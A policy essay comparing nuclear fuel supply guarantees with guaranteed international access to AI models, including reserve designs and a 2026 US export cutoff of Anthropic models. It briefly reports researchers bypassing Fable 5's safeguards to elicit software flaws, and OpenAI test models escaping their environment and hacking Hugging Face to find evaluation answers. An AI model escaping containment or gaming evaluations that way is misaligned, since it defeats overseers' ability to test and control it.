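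Alliances seem to have done more to stop US allies from building nuclear weapons than to stop them from enriching uranium. An American promise of protection gives a country less reason to want a bomb, and so less reason to keep the option of building one. But Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have such protection and enrich uranium anyway. The United States also repeated its promise to defend South Korea with all its forces, including nuclear ones, in the same fact sheet that supported South Korean enrichment. Alliances affect decisions about enrichment mostly because an ally has more to lose by defying the United States.

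This kind of pressure depends on the United States' willingness to refuse, which weakened in 2025 and 2026. Saudi Arabia had other companies bidding to build its reactors, and the Trump administration wanted the business for American firms. South Korea promised $350 billion of investment in the United States in the same document. Four days after the Saudi deal became public, the Korea Times editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) used it to argue for stronger South Korean rights. The Arms Control Association warns that Iran will be less likely to accept a long suspension if Saudi Arabia might have enrichment after two years. The 20% ceiling in the Saudi agreement is also far above the limit Iran accepted in 2015.

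Fear of attack may now also deter some countries from enriching uranium. Menton suggests that Saudi Arabia has to consider retaliation from Iran, whose own plants Israel and the United States have bombed.

Fuel guarantees are the weakest of these explanations. The UAE is the only case here in which a promise of fuel was clearly part of a state's decision to give up enrichment, and it was a loose promise within a much larger package of reactors, technology and political support. The package probably would have persuaded the UAE without the fuel promise, but it is harder to imagine it doing so without the reactors.

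### What defenders of the banks can still claim

Defenders can reply that the banks were meant to discourage new enrichment plants, not to talk Iran or Brazil out of plants they already had. According to Ruchkin, one aim that came out of the 2006 meeting was to reduce the incentive to build new national plants. By that standard, guarantees matter most for governments buying their first reactors. A guarantee might remove one argument for enrichment before those governments have an agency or company whose budget depends on it.

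Goldemberg argues that an IAEA reserve would protect a country in good standing from "unilateral political pressures" without discriminating between customers. That is an advantage over the UAE's agreement, in which the government most likely to apply such pressure also promises the fuel. A small country that distrusted the United States and Russia about equally might find the IAEA's bank in Kazakhstan more reassuring than any guarantee from either.

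The other claim is that a fuel bank takes away a pretext for enrichment. Once fuel is available from the IAEA, a government that insists on its own plant can no longer say it has no other protection against a cutoff. This is reasonable, but governments can easily switch to another justification. South Korea talks about selling fuel with its reactors, and Saudi Arabia talks about exports. Neither justification depends on the fear of a cutoff, and both banks were fully stocked when the two governments gave them.

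The better argument for fuel guarantees is that they help undecided governments choose against enrichment. The fuel bank in Kazakhstan cost about $150 million, less than Brazil's enrichment plant at Resende, so it would be good value if it persuaded even one government in fifty years. But undecided governments also watch what happens to each other. The UAE renounced enrichment before it had a reactor, while Saudi Arabia refused to do so for more than a decade and was then offered a route to enrichment. The UAE can now ask the United States to reopen the terms the UAE accepted.

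## What would guaranteed access to AI consist of, and how does it differ from fuel?

Low-enriched uranium (LEU) is a single product that suppliers sell by weight and enrichment level, so both sides of a fuel guarantee know what it covers. Access to AI is less clearly defined, because a supplier could promise use of a model over the internet, computing power, the chips that provide it, or a copy of the model itself. A cutoff would affect the customer very differently depending on which of these the supplier had promised.

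### What a supplier could guarantee

An AI model consists mainly of numbers called weights. Its developer sets them through training, a long computation that can occupy thousands of specialised chips. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most customers have neither and use a hosted model instead. They send requests over the internet to computers that the developer or a cloud company runs, and get answers back. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, mostly reach customers this way.

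A developer can end this kind of access within minutes by closing an account or blocking a country. Its government can also force it to end access, as the United States did in June 2026 with two models from the American company Anthropic, according to Lawfare. Developers already routinely refuse whole countries. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) reports that in January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria from their chatbots.

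A customer can also rent computing power in a data centre and choose which model to run there. The data centre's owner can cut the customer off just as quickly. Dennis and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage, because donors can adjust or withdraw cloud access as needs change. It is the main drawback for a customer worried about a cutoff, although a customer that had kept copies of its model and data could move to another provider.

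Chips in the customer's own building are safer because they keep working for several years even if the seller, or a government that controls exports, blocks further supply. This could change with a design described in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), in which chips have a second processor that needs regular digital certificates from another party. If the certificates stopped coming, the chip would slow down or stop working. A government that bought such chips would therefore still need the supplier's permission to use them.

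Once a customer has a copy of the weights on its own computers, nobody can withdraw it, and the developer can only hold back later versions. This makes weights the most valuable thing to guarantee, but it also gives developers the most reason to refuse, since a customer could remove the model's protections against misuse or let the weights be stolen. Sellers of low-enriched uranium worry much less about what happens after delivery.

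### What the proposals offer, and on what terms

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, say that AI governance lacks systematic mechanisms for sharing AI's benefits. There are many proposals, however. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international body that would use its members' money to buy or develop AI systems and distribute them to people the market serves badly. More speculatively, the Collaborative could reduce tension between states by giving them a legitimate route to powerful AI. It would resemble a jointly owned enrichment company more than an emergency fuel stock.

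Belfield proposes two institutions. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set safety standards for training frontier models, check that countries followed them and promote wider access. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. Countries could still train their own models, but they would have to regulate their developers and accept monitoring. The condition is therefore closer to nuclear safeguards than to the old demand that customers give up enrichment. Belfield expects that the agency would probably start with US allies and without China, and that big chip importers such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia might resent the rules.

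Under this plan, a compliant country would get permission to buy chips, but no promise of a replacement supply if its supplier stopped selling. Fuel banks exist to protect customers from the leverage this kind of dependence gives suppliers, but Belfield treats the dependence as a strength. Chips are hard to stockpile because each generation is soon out of date, so withholding new ones would quickly leave a rule-breaker unable to compete.

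Dennis and colleagues survey many ways of sharing AI, including providing computing power, data, technical training, money and subsidised access to models. They also discuss what donors might want in return, such as compliance with safety standards or diplomatic support. Some donors might require recipients to use their cloud or forbid them to develop competing models, and the ban would be a forgoing condition for AI. Dennis and colleagues warn that such terms could stop a country from building its own abilities. A broken promise could be worse, because it might leave a country that had planned around shared AI more vulnerable than if nobody had offered it.

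The strictest terms are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI far beyond human ability until people know how to do it safely. Parties would ban training runs of more than a trillion trillion calculations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took, and keep all but the smallest groups of AI chips in monitored facilities.

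In return, parties could go on using existing models and buying chips. Sales to parties would be approved by default, and sales to outsiders would be denied by default. If necessary, parties could also stop outsiders from renting their chips or using their models over the internet. Unlike the fuel proposals of 2004 to 2007, this treaty would limit the suppliers as well. But the United States and China would at first be the only members of its governing council, each with a veto, and the council might be able to switch off a country's chips remotely if nobody could verify how the country was using them.

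*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the US government could offer monitored access to unreleased frontier models to win support for international agreements. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", whose members would regulate their developers, share benefits broadly and withhold key inputs from outsiders. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several plans, including some that would let only an international laboratory build the largest models, much as ElBaradei wanted multinational control of enrichment.

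Neither Belfield's agreement nor the options in Dennis and colleagues include a real equivalent of a fuel bank. The regional computing "banks" that Dennis and colleagues mention come closest, but they are shared pools for everyday use, not emergency stocks. The draft treaty would instead let its council limit chip production to prevent stockpiling, because a country with a large stock of chips could leave the treaty and race for superintelligence. But a country might also want that stock as protection against a cutoff.

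### How AI differs from fuel

| | LEU | Hosted model | Weights on the customer's own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage life | Decades | None | Indefinite for weights, a few years for chips |
| Effect of a cutoff | Reactor runs until it next needs fuel | Service stops at once | Service continues without updates |
| Obsolescence | Almost none | Supplier replaces old models | Starts within months |
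| Substitutes | LEU from another seller | Another hosted model, or an open-weight one | Newer open-weight models |
| Supplier's view of use | Little; IAEA inspectors check | Can read every request | None |
| Breadth of use | Mostly electricity | Most office and technical work | The same |

Uranium-235 decays so slowly that LEU stored today will be just as useful in fifty years, as long as its cylinders still meet transport standards. A model's weights keep equally well but can't be used without chips, which Scher and colleagues expect to last only a few years. However, a reload of LEU is spent after about three years in a reactor, while one copy of a model can answer any number of requests for as long as its owner has chips and electricity.

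Hosted AI models are also easier to replace than reactor fuel. A customer that loses one model can often switch to another within days if the new supplier is willing. The customer has to test the new model on its own work, but a reactor operator has to wait years for a regulator to approve a different fuel assembly.

A seller of LEU relies on IAEA inspectors to report any diversion, whereas the company behind a hosted AI model handles every request itself. Many of these companies already look for users who are trying to make biological weapons, as Scher and colleagues note. The supplier therefore has evidence about its customers' activities that no uranium seller has ever had, but a foreign company can also read a ministry's confidential work, with no neutral inspector in between.

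The IAEA can describe its fuel bank as three reloads for a large reactor, but AI has so many uses that nobody can say how much access would be enough. The forbidden uses of AI are also harder to separate from the permitted ones. A model that finds weaknesses in a government's own computer networks can find them in another country's, and there is no further step, comparable to enriching uranium, for inspectors to watch.

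### A reactor and a ministry after a cutoff

Suppose a foreign government orders its companies to stop supplying a country on 1 March. The country has a reactor that refuels every 18 months and last did so six months earlier. Its benefits ministry uses a hosted model to process 10,000 claims a day.

The reactor keeps running on the fuel already inside it until the following March, even if its operator has no other stock. That gives the government a year to find another seller, apply to a fuel bank or settle the dispute.

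The ministry loses its service on 1 March. If its staff can process 2,000 claims a day by hand, another 8,000 pile up every working day, and after four weeks 160,000 people are waiting. LEU from the bank in Kazakhstan might take four months to reach a fuel plant, which is tolerable for a reactor, but an AI reserve that slow would be nearly useless to the ministry. The reserve would have to start working within hours, so somebody would need to have approved the ministry and tested its connection before the dispute began.

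### Open-weight models as a stockpile

A government can already build something like a stockpile by downloading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can copy. It doesn't need to be on good terms with the developer, and the developer can't take the model back.

The hardware is affordable, at least on a small scale. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips hold 1,280 gigabytes and cost about $500,000 in 2025. One set of 16 could serve an office but not a whole government. The $150 million that donors spent on the fuel bank in Kazakhstan would have bought 300 sets at that price, before paying for buildings, electricity and staff. The chips would also need replacing every few years.

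In early 2025 Dennis and colleagues judged that the best open models were relatively close to the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Later that year Scher and colleagues counted two models that anyone can download, China's DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, among those near the frontier.

More recently, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, put American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Finke compared countries rather than open and closed models, but a government that could download only Chinese models would probably be at least seven months behind the frontier.

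A stored model falls further behind the newest models every month. If a country downloaded a model that was seven months behind and could get nothing newer, its model would be nineteen months behind a year later. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a rival could train a model to match the stored one two years later with a ninth of the original computation.

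How much this matters depends on the job. The stored model would process benefit claims as well in two years as on the first day. It would be much less useful for defending a network against attackers with newer models, or for helping a drug company compete with foreign firms. A stockpile of models therefore protects routine services better than it protects a country's security or competitive position.

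A stockpile of open model weights also needs restocking, and developers have no duty to keep publishing them. Dennis and colleagues warn that the future of open models may depend on whether the market stays competitive as development costs grow.

### An illustrative AI reserve

As an illustration, an AI reserve modelled on the IAEA fuel bank could work like this:

1. Several developers deposit the weights of a recent frontier model with an international custodian and replace them every six months.
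2. The custodian keeps the weights, and chips of its own, in a country that is not a leading AI power. The host gives up its legal means of seizing them, as Kazakhstan did for the IAEA's LEU.
3. Countries qualify in advance by accepting rules against misuse. They can call on the reserve if a supplier cuts them off for political reasons and nobody else will serve them.
4. The custodian's director decides each request within a day. Suppliers and their governments have no vote.
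5. The country uses the model over the internet for up to a year and pays the cost. It never receives the weights.

The custodian would need its chips in place before any emergency, because even the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, according to Finke. In normal times the custodian could rent out the chips to help pay for replacements, then take them back when a member needed them.

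Theft is the most serious objection. Someone who stole LEU would still need an enrichment plant to make a weapon from it, and inspectors would notice the missing cylinder. Someone who stole weights could copy them, leaving nothing missing. In *Part III* of a study of tamper-resistant AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn that a thief might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company yet had security likely to stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. A new agency would need better security than the companies had, while foreign intelligence services tried to break in.

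The custodian could limit misuse fairly well as long as members only sent requests, because it could refuse dangerous ones and suspend offenders. Judging who qualified would be harder, because a supplier that cuts off a country may well accuse it of misuse, such as cyberattacks, and the director would have a day to decide whether that was true. If an accusation were enough to disqualify a country, the countries most likely to need the reserve could not use it, which is the same fault a Brazilian diplomat found in the fuel banks.

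The chips are another weak point, because a chipmaker's government could block a release that the director had approved if it could switch the chips off remotely. Aarne and Petrie discuss a similar danger, that one of two rival blocs could use a deliberate flaw in a chip's licensing mechanism to restrict the other's computers. They suggest fitting each chip with two control processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if the processors' outputs do not match.

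Suppliers could also weaken an AI reserve by ending their deposits, because it would soon be out of date. The bank in Kazakhstan would still hold its LEU if every supplier stopped cooperating with it.

A simpler reserve would hold only open-weight models and guarantee the computing power to run them. It would contain no secret weights to steal and would not need developers' consent. Its models might be several months behind the best closed ones, but for a benefits ministry that lag would matter less than removing the risk of theft. Closed models would be worth storing mainly for security work, and developers and their governments would probably be least willing to deposit them for that purpose.

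### Is the nuclear comparison useful?

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) reject nuclear models for AI altogether. They point out that nuclear weapons require special materials, which governments can withhold and inspectors can detect from tiny traces. AI is software with uses throughout society, so they doubt that anyone could contain it. They suggest learning from the US Food and Drug Administration and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change instead.

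Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, accept that advanced chips are the closest equivalent to enriched uranium but think the comparison is weak. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of chips to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware. They also argue that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

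Belfield replies that a finished model may be intangible software, but training one at the frontier takes expensive equipment and a lot of electricity. Governments could monitor training much as they monitor enrichment. Belfield adds that many steps in making AI chips are each controlled by one to three companies, while each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield concedes that the proposals would be much less convincing if progress stopped requiring more computing power.

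Hatz defends the comparison differently, after reviewing 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them use it to borrow concepts, learn from failures or win attention for ambitious ideas, none of which requires the technologies to be alike. Even finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI counts as a useful lesson. That is fair, but almost any comparison could meet this standard.

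Most of this dispute is about stopping dangerous AI from spreading. A supply guarantee depends much less on the comparison, because it assumes only that some countries rely on foreign suppliers who might cut them off. But the critics' point about substitutes still matters. Horowitz and Kahn raise the possibility that open models will be good enough for most business and core military uses, in which case countries would have little need for a guaranteed supply of closed ones. Governments can download open models, but they would still need chips to run them, and only a few companies make the best chips. The comparison with enriched uranium therefore fits computing power better than it fits models.

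## Would guaranteed access to AI dampen demand for national programs?

The closest thing to a test came in June 2026, when an American order shut off two of Anthropic's models worldwide for nearly three weeks. Nobody had been guaranteed access to those models, so the episode can't show whether a guarantee would have changed any government's plans. But it made the theoretical danger of losing access real, and what the European Union has published since then shows how it reacted.

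### The order of 12 June

Anthropic's Mythos is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, which helps attackers as well as defenders. From April the company let only selected organisations use an early version, Mythos Preview, to repair their own systems. On 2 June it confirmed it would add 150 organisations in about 15 countries, according to CPO Magazine. On 9 June it released the finished model to a small number of trusted partners as Mythos 5 and to the general public as Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards.

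Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models remained available.

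The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this extension unprecedented. The department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that those concerned particular buyers. This letter, which the government did not make public, covered every non-American in the world.

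The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models could find the same flaws. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls after reassessing what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

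### What Europe lost

Accounts of Europe's losses conflict, but ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, probably lost the prospect of access to Mythos 5 rather than a working service. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that European organisations gained access to the model on 2 June, lost it ten days later and regained it when the order ended. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, also reports that ENISA was cut off. But Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 by 2 June, and an ENISA official said around then that the agency had no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The two sides were still discussing conditions, including how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems (heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*).

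Europe also regained access more slowly than those dates suggest. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of "trusted partners", mainly American companies and agencies, use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 stayed with approved American organisations. ENISA got it only in September, after months of negotiation and without the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Some early testers of Mythos Preview, including Cisco, kept their access throughout.

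The immediate damage was probably small. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5, but they had only had access for three days and could go back to whatever they had used the week before. The speed of the cutoff is more worrying for anyone designing a guarantee, because Anthropic had no time to warn its customers and no legal way to keep serving them.

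The reason for the order also complicates the comparison with nuclear fuel. Unlike LEU, a model can turn out to have a defect after delivery, and its government may then want to withdraw it from all users. The Angarsk reserve doesn't cover disruptions with technical causes. Under a similar rule for AI, the United States could have argued that the June cutoff was a safety recall and therefore entitled nobody to replacement supply.

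### Plans made before and after

European politicians reacted as if the cutoff had proved that Europe should build its own models. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, quotes several of them. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. The European AI Forum, an industry body, called for tripling public funding for European models.

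Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, instead asked for access in her first public response to losing it. She told G7 leaders on 17 June that it was in both sides' interest for Europeans to be able to use the best models safely, according to Newswav's *EU chief says Europe, US need to be ‘strong partners in AI’*.

Some of the EU's most ambitious measures came too early to be responses to the cutoff.

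| Date in 2026 | EU measure | Money named | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Contest to build an open frontier model | None in the announcement of the winner | Before the cutoff; winner chosen a week after it |
| 3 June | Technological sovereignty package | €422 billion of investment over ten years | Before |
| 7 July | Action plan on cybersecurity and AI | €300 million in pledges | After |
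| 13 November | Appeal for more computing power | €500 billion of investment | After |

A consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, won the contest. It will train an open model with more than 400 billion weights that works in all 24 official EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). The June package is meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission had not settled who would pay. Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control.

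The July plan responds more directly. The Commission and ENISA are to write a blueprint by the end of the year for access to advanced models, including what to do if a supplier or foreign government withdraws one. The Commission will also consider buying access jointly for several countries. None of this has legal force, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, found little in the plan beyond recommendations and reliance on negotiated access to American models.

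In September von der Leyen told the European Parliament that Europe could get the most value from frontier technology without developing it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift from 2025, when the official line was that European AI was essential to independence. Yet two months later she wanted €500 billion of European investment in computing power so that start-ups could build advanced AI, according to B.T.'s *Von der Leyen* (2026). The two positions are compatible if the aim is a strong AI industry running on European computers, whoever trains the best model, and they also leave the Commission free to change its mind.

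Other countries also made their clearest choices before June. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel had joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply and manufacturing, and India joined in February. These governments accepted closer technological ties with the United States before they had seen it cut off foreign users of a frontier model, so their membership is weak evidence of what they have wanted since.

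### Why access might be enough

Cost is the best reason to expect most governments to settle for access. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects the cost of staying at the frontier. The memo, by 29 researchers and policy specialists, calls for middle-sized countries to build models together, so there was no reason to exaggerate the cost.

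| Projected cost, billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading cluster of AI chips | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

These figures assume that past growth rates continue, and Epoch AI, the research group that supplied the baselines, warns that such projections are unreliable. Most other forecasts are higher. Each figure covers only one training run or one cluster, and a leading company may pay for several in a year. A country with a $500 billion economy would spend about 4% of a year's output on the 2028 cluster, then have to replace the chips a few years later. The €300 million in the EU's July plan would pay for less than a third of one leading training run in 2026.

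Small countries are at a particular disadvantage in training their own models. The cost of using a model rises with the number of users, but the cost of training it is the same whether five million people use it or five hundred million. A small enrichment plant has a similar problem, though the sums are far smaller. A government that rents a hosted model pays for its own use, while other customers worldwide cover most of the training cost.

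European officials' actions fit this reasoning. They negotiated for more than three months to get Mythos for ENISA, which already had access to OpenAI models, according to Newman (2026), *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that a gap of a few percentage points in ability might not justify an all-out race. She would prefer smaller, more efficient European models.

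Most governments have hardly any demand for frontier training that a guarantee could reduce. A guarantee could make a difference to the fairly few countries with enough money, chips and researchers to consider a serious attempt, alone or with others. But these countries also have the most reasons besides secure supply to train their own models.

### Dependency or weakness

Abecassis and colleagues argue in their memo that such countries face a choice between "dependency" and "weakness". If they rely on American or Chinese models, they become dependent on governments that could restrict service, copy their data, withhold the best versions or impose unfair terms. If they limit their use of foreign AI to avoid this, they fall behind economically and militarily.

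A promise not to cut off supply addresses only part of the first problem. The supplier of a hosted model could still read confidential requests, and the model's developer would still have decided how it answers questions about politics or religion.

The choice is less stark than the memo suggests. A ministry can use a hosted American model for routine work, an open-weight model on its own computers for confidential work, and no AI where failure would be intolerable. Abecassis and colleagues accept that open models may be adequate for many commercial purposes. In one passage they say these models lag by three months, and in another by more than six. They mainly worry that governments will stop developers from publishing weights once open models become dangerous enough. That prediction seems more plausible now that the United States has restricted a model whose weights were never public.

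Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey add an argument about safety. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to the evaluation. The same month, Mythos 5 behaved alarmingly in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Even a country with perfectly secure access to these models would have had no say in how the companies trained and tested them. Hatz also signed the 2025 memo, so the two works are not independent, but the memo did not make this argument.

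It is a better argument for influence than for building another model. If Sweden had owned a share of a multinational model in July, OpenAI's test environment would have been just as leaky. A partnership would control only its own training, though a good safety record might put pressure on competitors. The EU's AI Act is a more direct tool. Since August, it has let the Commission fine developers of the riskiest general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or require them to withdraw a model from the EU market. But these powers mostly apply after a developer has trained the model.

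### Could middle-sized countries build one together?

The proposed alternative is a multinational partnership whose members share the costs and have guaranteed access to what it builds. Abecassis and colleagues describe it as feasible within a few years, although keeping up afterwards would probably take much more investment.

Computing power is the obvious difficulty. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other six G7 countries together had 79,000, so the American total was almost 14 times that of the six. This somewhat overstates the American advantage, because rival companies divide the American chips among themselves, while a partnership would pool its own. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Together they could hold around half the American total of 2025, or more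 if newer chips are much faster than the H100, but the American total will have grown by then.

Those chips would be in different countries, and training has usually required them to be in one place. According to a RAND report that Hatz or Andersson Lipcsey co-wrote, data centres in several countries can now work on the same training run, though nobody has demonstrated the newer techniques at the scale of the largest models. Pooling also produces no extra chips, and the report projects that Europe will remain well behind the United States through 2030.

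The evidence on researchers is weaker. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That would include a French scientist who has spent twenty years in California, so the figure shows that other countries produce talent but not that they could get it back.

A partnership would also run on American chips. The memo states this in its notes and assumes that the United States will keep selling them. The plan would still have some value if sales stopped, because members could keep using the chips they already had. But the United States could slow the next generation of models by refusing to sell the next generation of chips.

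On this evidence, a partnership could probably train a good model that trails the best American ones by some months. The stronger claim, that it could match the best models and keep up with them, depends on techniques that haven't worked at full scale and budgets that no government has approved. DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, the memo's examples of doing more with fewer resources, were behind the leaders when the memo appeared.

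Ownership alone would not secure supply either, as Iran found with its share in Eurodif. The memo leaves open whether a central body would run the shared models or license them to members. If a member received a copy of the weights, its partners could not cut off its access. If the model ran only in a French or German data centre, the other members would still depend on a foreign host, although probably a friendlier one than before.

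### Which motives would access satisfy?

Of the motives for national programs, guaranteed access best addresses the fear of a cutoff. That fear matters most to countries that use a great deal of foreign AI, have friendly relations with the United States and have no serious prospect of building a frontier model, such as the smaller EU members. A credible promise of access could well persuade them to leave training to others. Shared ownership would protect them better if they held the weights, but they would have to spend far more, and no cutoff has so far lasted three weeks.

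Hedging differs for AI because no treaty forbids military use of an advanced model in the way the NPT forbids a bomb, so a government doesn't have to stop short of military use. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, responded to the cutoff by describing AI capability as the central question for national defence. Hosted access suits defence poorly because the supplier could read requests and forbid some uses. A partnership would be better, although members might disagree about whose wars the model could be used in. States with large armed forces or dangerous neighbours will probably want their own models even if access is guaranteed.

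Access can't satisfy a wish for status, and rationing may strengthen that wish. American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. ENISA got it in September without version 5.1, and Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the first foreign testers of the original Mythos, didn't get 5.1 either, according to Techzine. A founding seat in a partnership would offer more status, because members would help make the rules and could present the model as partly theirs. This would appeal to governments that already see themselves as technological powers. France is the most likely example, since two prominent politicians there described the cutoff as being "unplugged" by others. For most countries the wish for status is weaker than it was with enrichment, because almost no country has a frontier model and lacking one is no embarrassment.

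Industrial interests within a country conflict, because cheap, dependable access helps every bank and factory that uses AI but hurts local companies that sell models. Mistral was reportedly seeking $3.5 billion from investors in June, and part of its appeal is that it isn't American. A credible American guarantee would weaken that appeal. A partnership might not help Mistral much either, since Mistral would compete with the shared model unless it helped build it. Governments with a promising AI company of their own will therefore hear strong objections to both guarantees and partnerships.

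A country may also want a say over a model's language, values and behaviour, a motive with no real equivalent in reactor fuel. Access on the supplier's terms doesn't provide this. But the country can get much of what it wants by training an existing open model further on local material, which costs far less than starting from nothing.

### Data centres and adapted models

Governments use the phrase "national AI program" for local data centres, adapted models and frontier training alike, and a guarantee would affect these differently.

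Guaranteed access would most reduce demand for frontier training, which is the expensive part of a national program and, for those who worry about a race to build ever more powerful AI, the dangerous part. Demand for adapted models would hardly change. People will want public services in Maltese or Estonian no matter how reliable American companies become, which is partly why EUROPA covers 24 languages.

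Demand for data centres might even rise, because a guarantee that let a country keep running a model after a dispute would require chips on its own territory. Governments also have reasons to build data centres that are unrelated to Mythos. According to the Commission, EU companies' share of the European cloud market fell from about 29% in 2017 to about 15%, and the June package was partly an attempt to reverse this.

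A delivery of low-enriched uranium doesn't enable a country to enrich uranium itself, but a large data centre that runs AI models can usually train them too. If suppliers wanted guarantees to limit the number of countries able to build frontier models, guaranteeing access to models hosted abroad would serve them better than supplying chips for local data centres, though customers would find local chips more reassuring.

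### When the guarantor is the likeliest to cut supply

A promise from an AI company would not have helped anyone in June, because Anthropic would have had to switch the models off whatever its contracts said. The American government would have to give the guarantee itself, but many customers now think of it as the main risk, which was also the problem with free American fuel for Iran.

Using several suppliers helps less when the same government regulates them all. ENISA has models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, but the US government regulates both companies. In June it also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Diversifying would require a supplier under another government, and for most American allies the only other country with suppliers near the frontier is China.

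The guarantee's terms could remove some of the risk. The United States could promise to give notice and written reasons before any restriction, and to let customers keep using the previous model in the meantime. It could also promise to restrict foreign and American users equally. The June order did this by accident, because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart, and so it hurt the United States too. Once the government could favour American organisations, it did so, four days before it lifted the controls for everyone else.

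No American government is likely to sign away its power to act in an emergency. Any agreement would probably keep exceptions for national security, which the June order cited, just as the British fuel guarantee kept exceptions for export standards. The terms might also have to outlast the president who agreed to them. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* notes that Donald Trump will have left office before many of the EU package's measures are due to take effect. European governments are planning for American policy under any president, and a friendlier one would reassure them only for a term or two.

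For that reason, customers will value model weights and chips on their own soil, or with a neutral custodian, more than a signed promise. They will also value their ability to retaliate. The EU, for example, has the power to exclude a model from its market of about 450 million people. Before that power took effect, a Commission spokesman said the EU would use it to secure access to Mythos if necessary, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. ENISA got the model about five weeks after the power took effect, though the timing may be a coincidence, since the two sides had been talking since May. Smaller countries can't make a comparable threat.

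A multinational model could give countries that rely on American AI an alternative. It would only need to be good enough for hospitals and ministries to switch to it within days, even if it fell short of the frontier. The United States would then gain little by cutting these countries off and would lose paying customers. But the countries best placed to trust an American guarantee would then be those that had already paid for an alternative, so the guarantee would save them much less money than its supporters hope.
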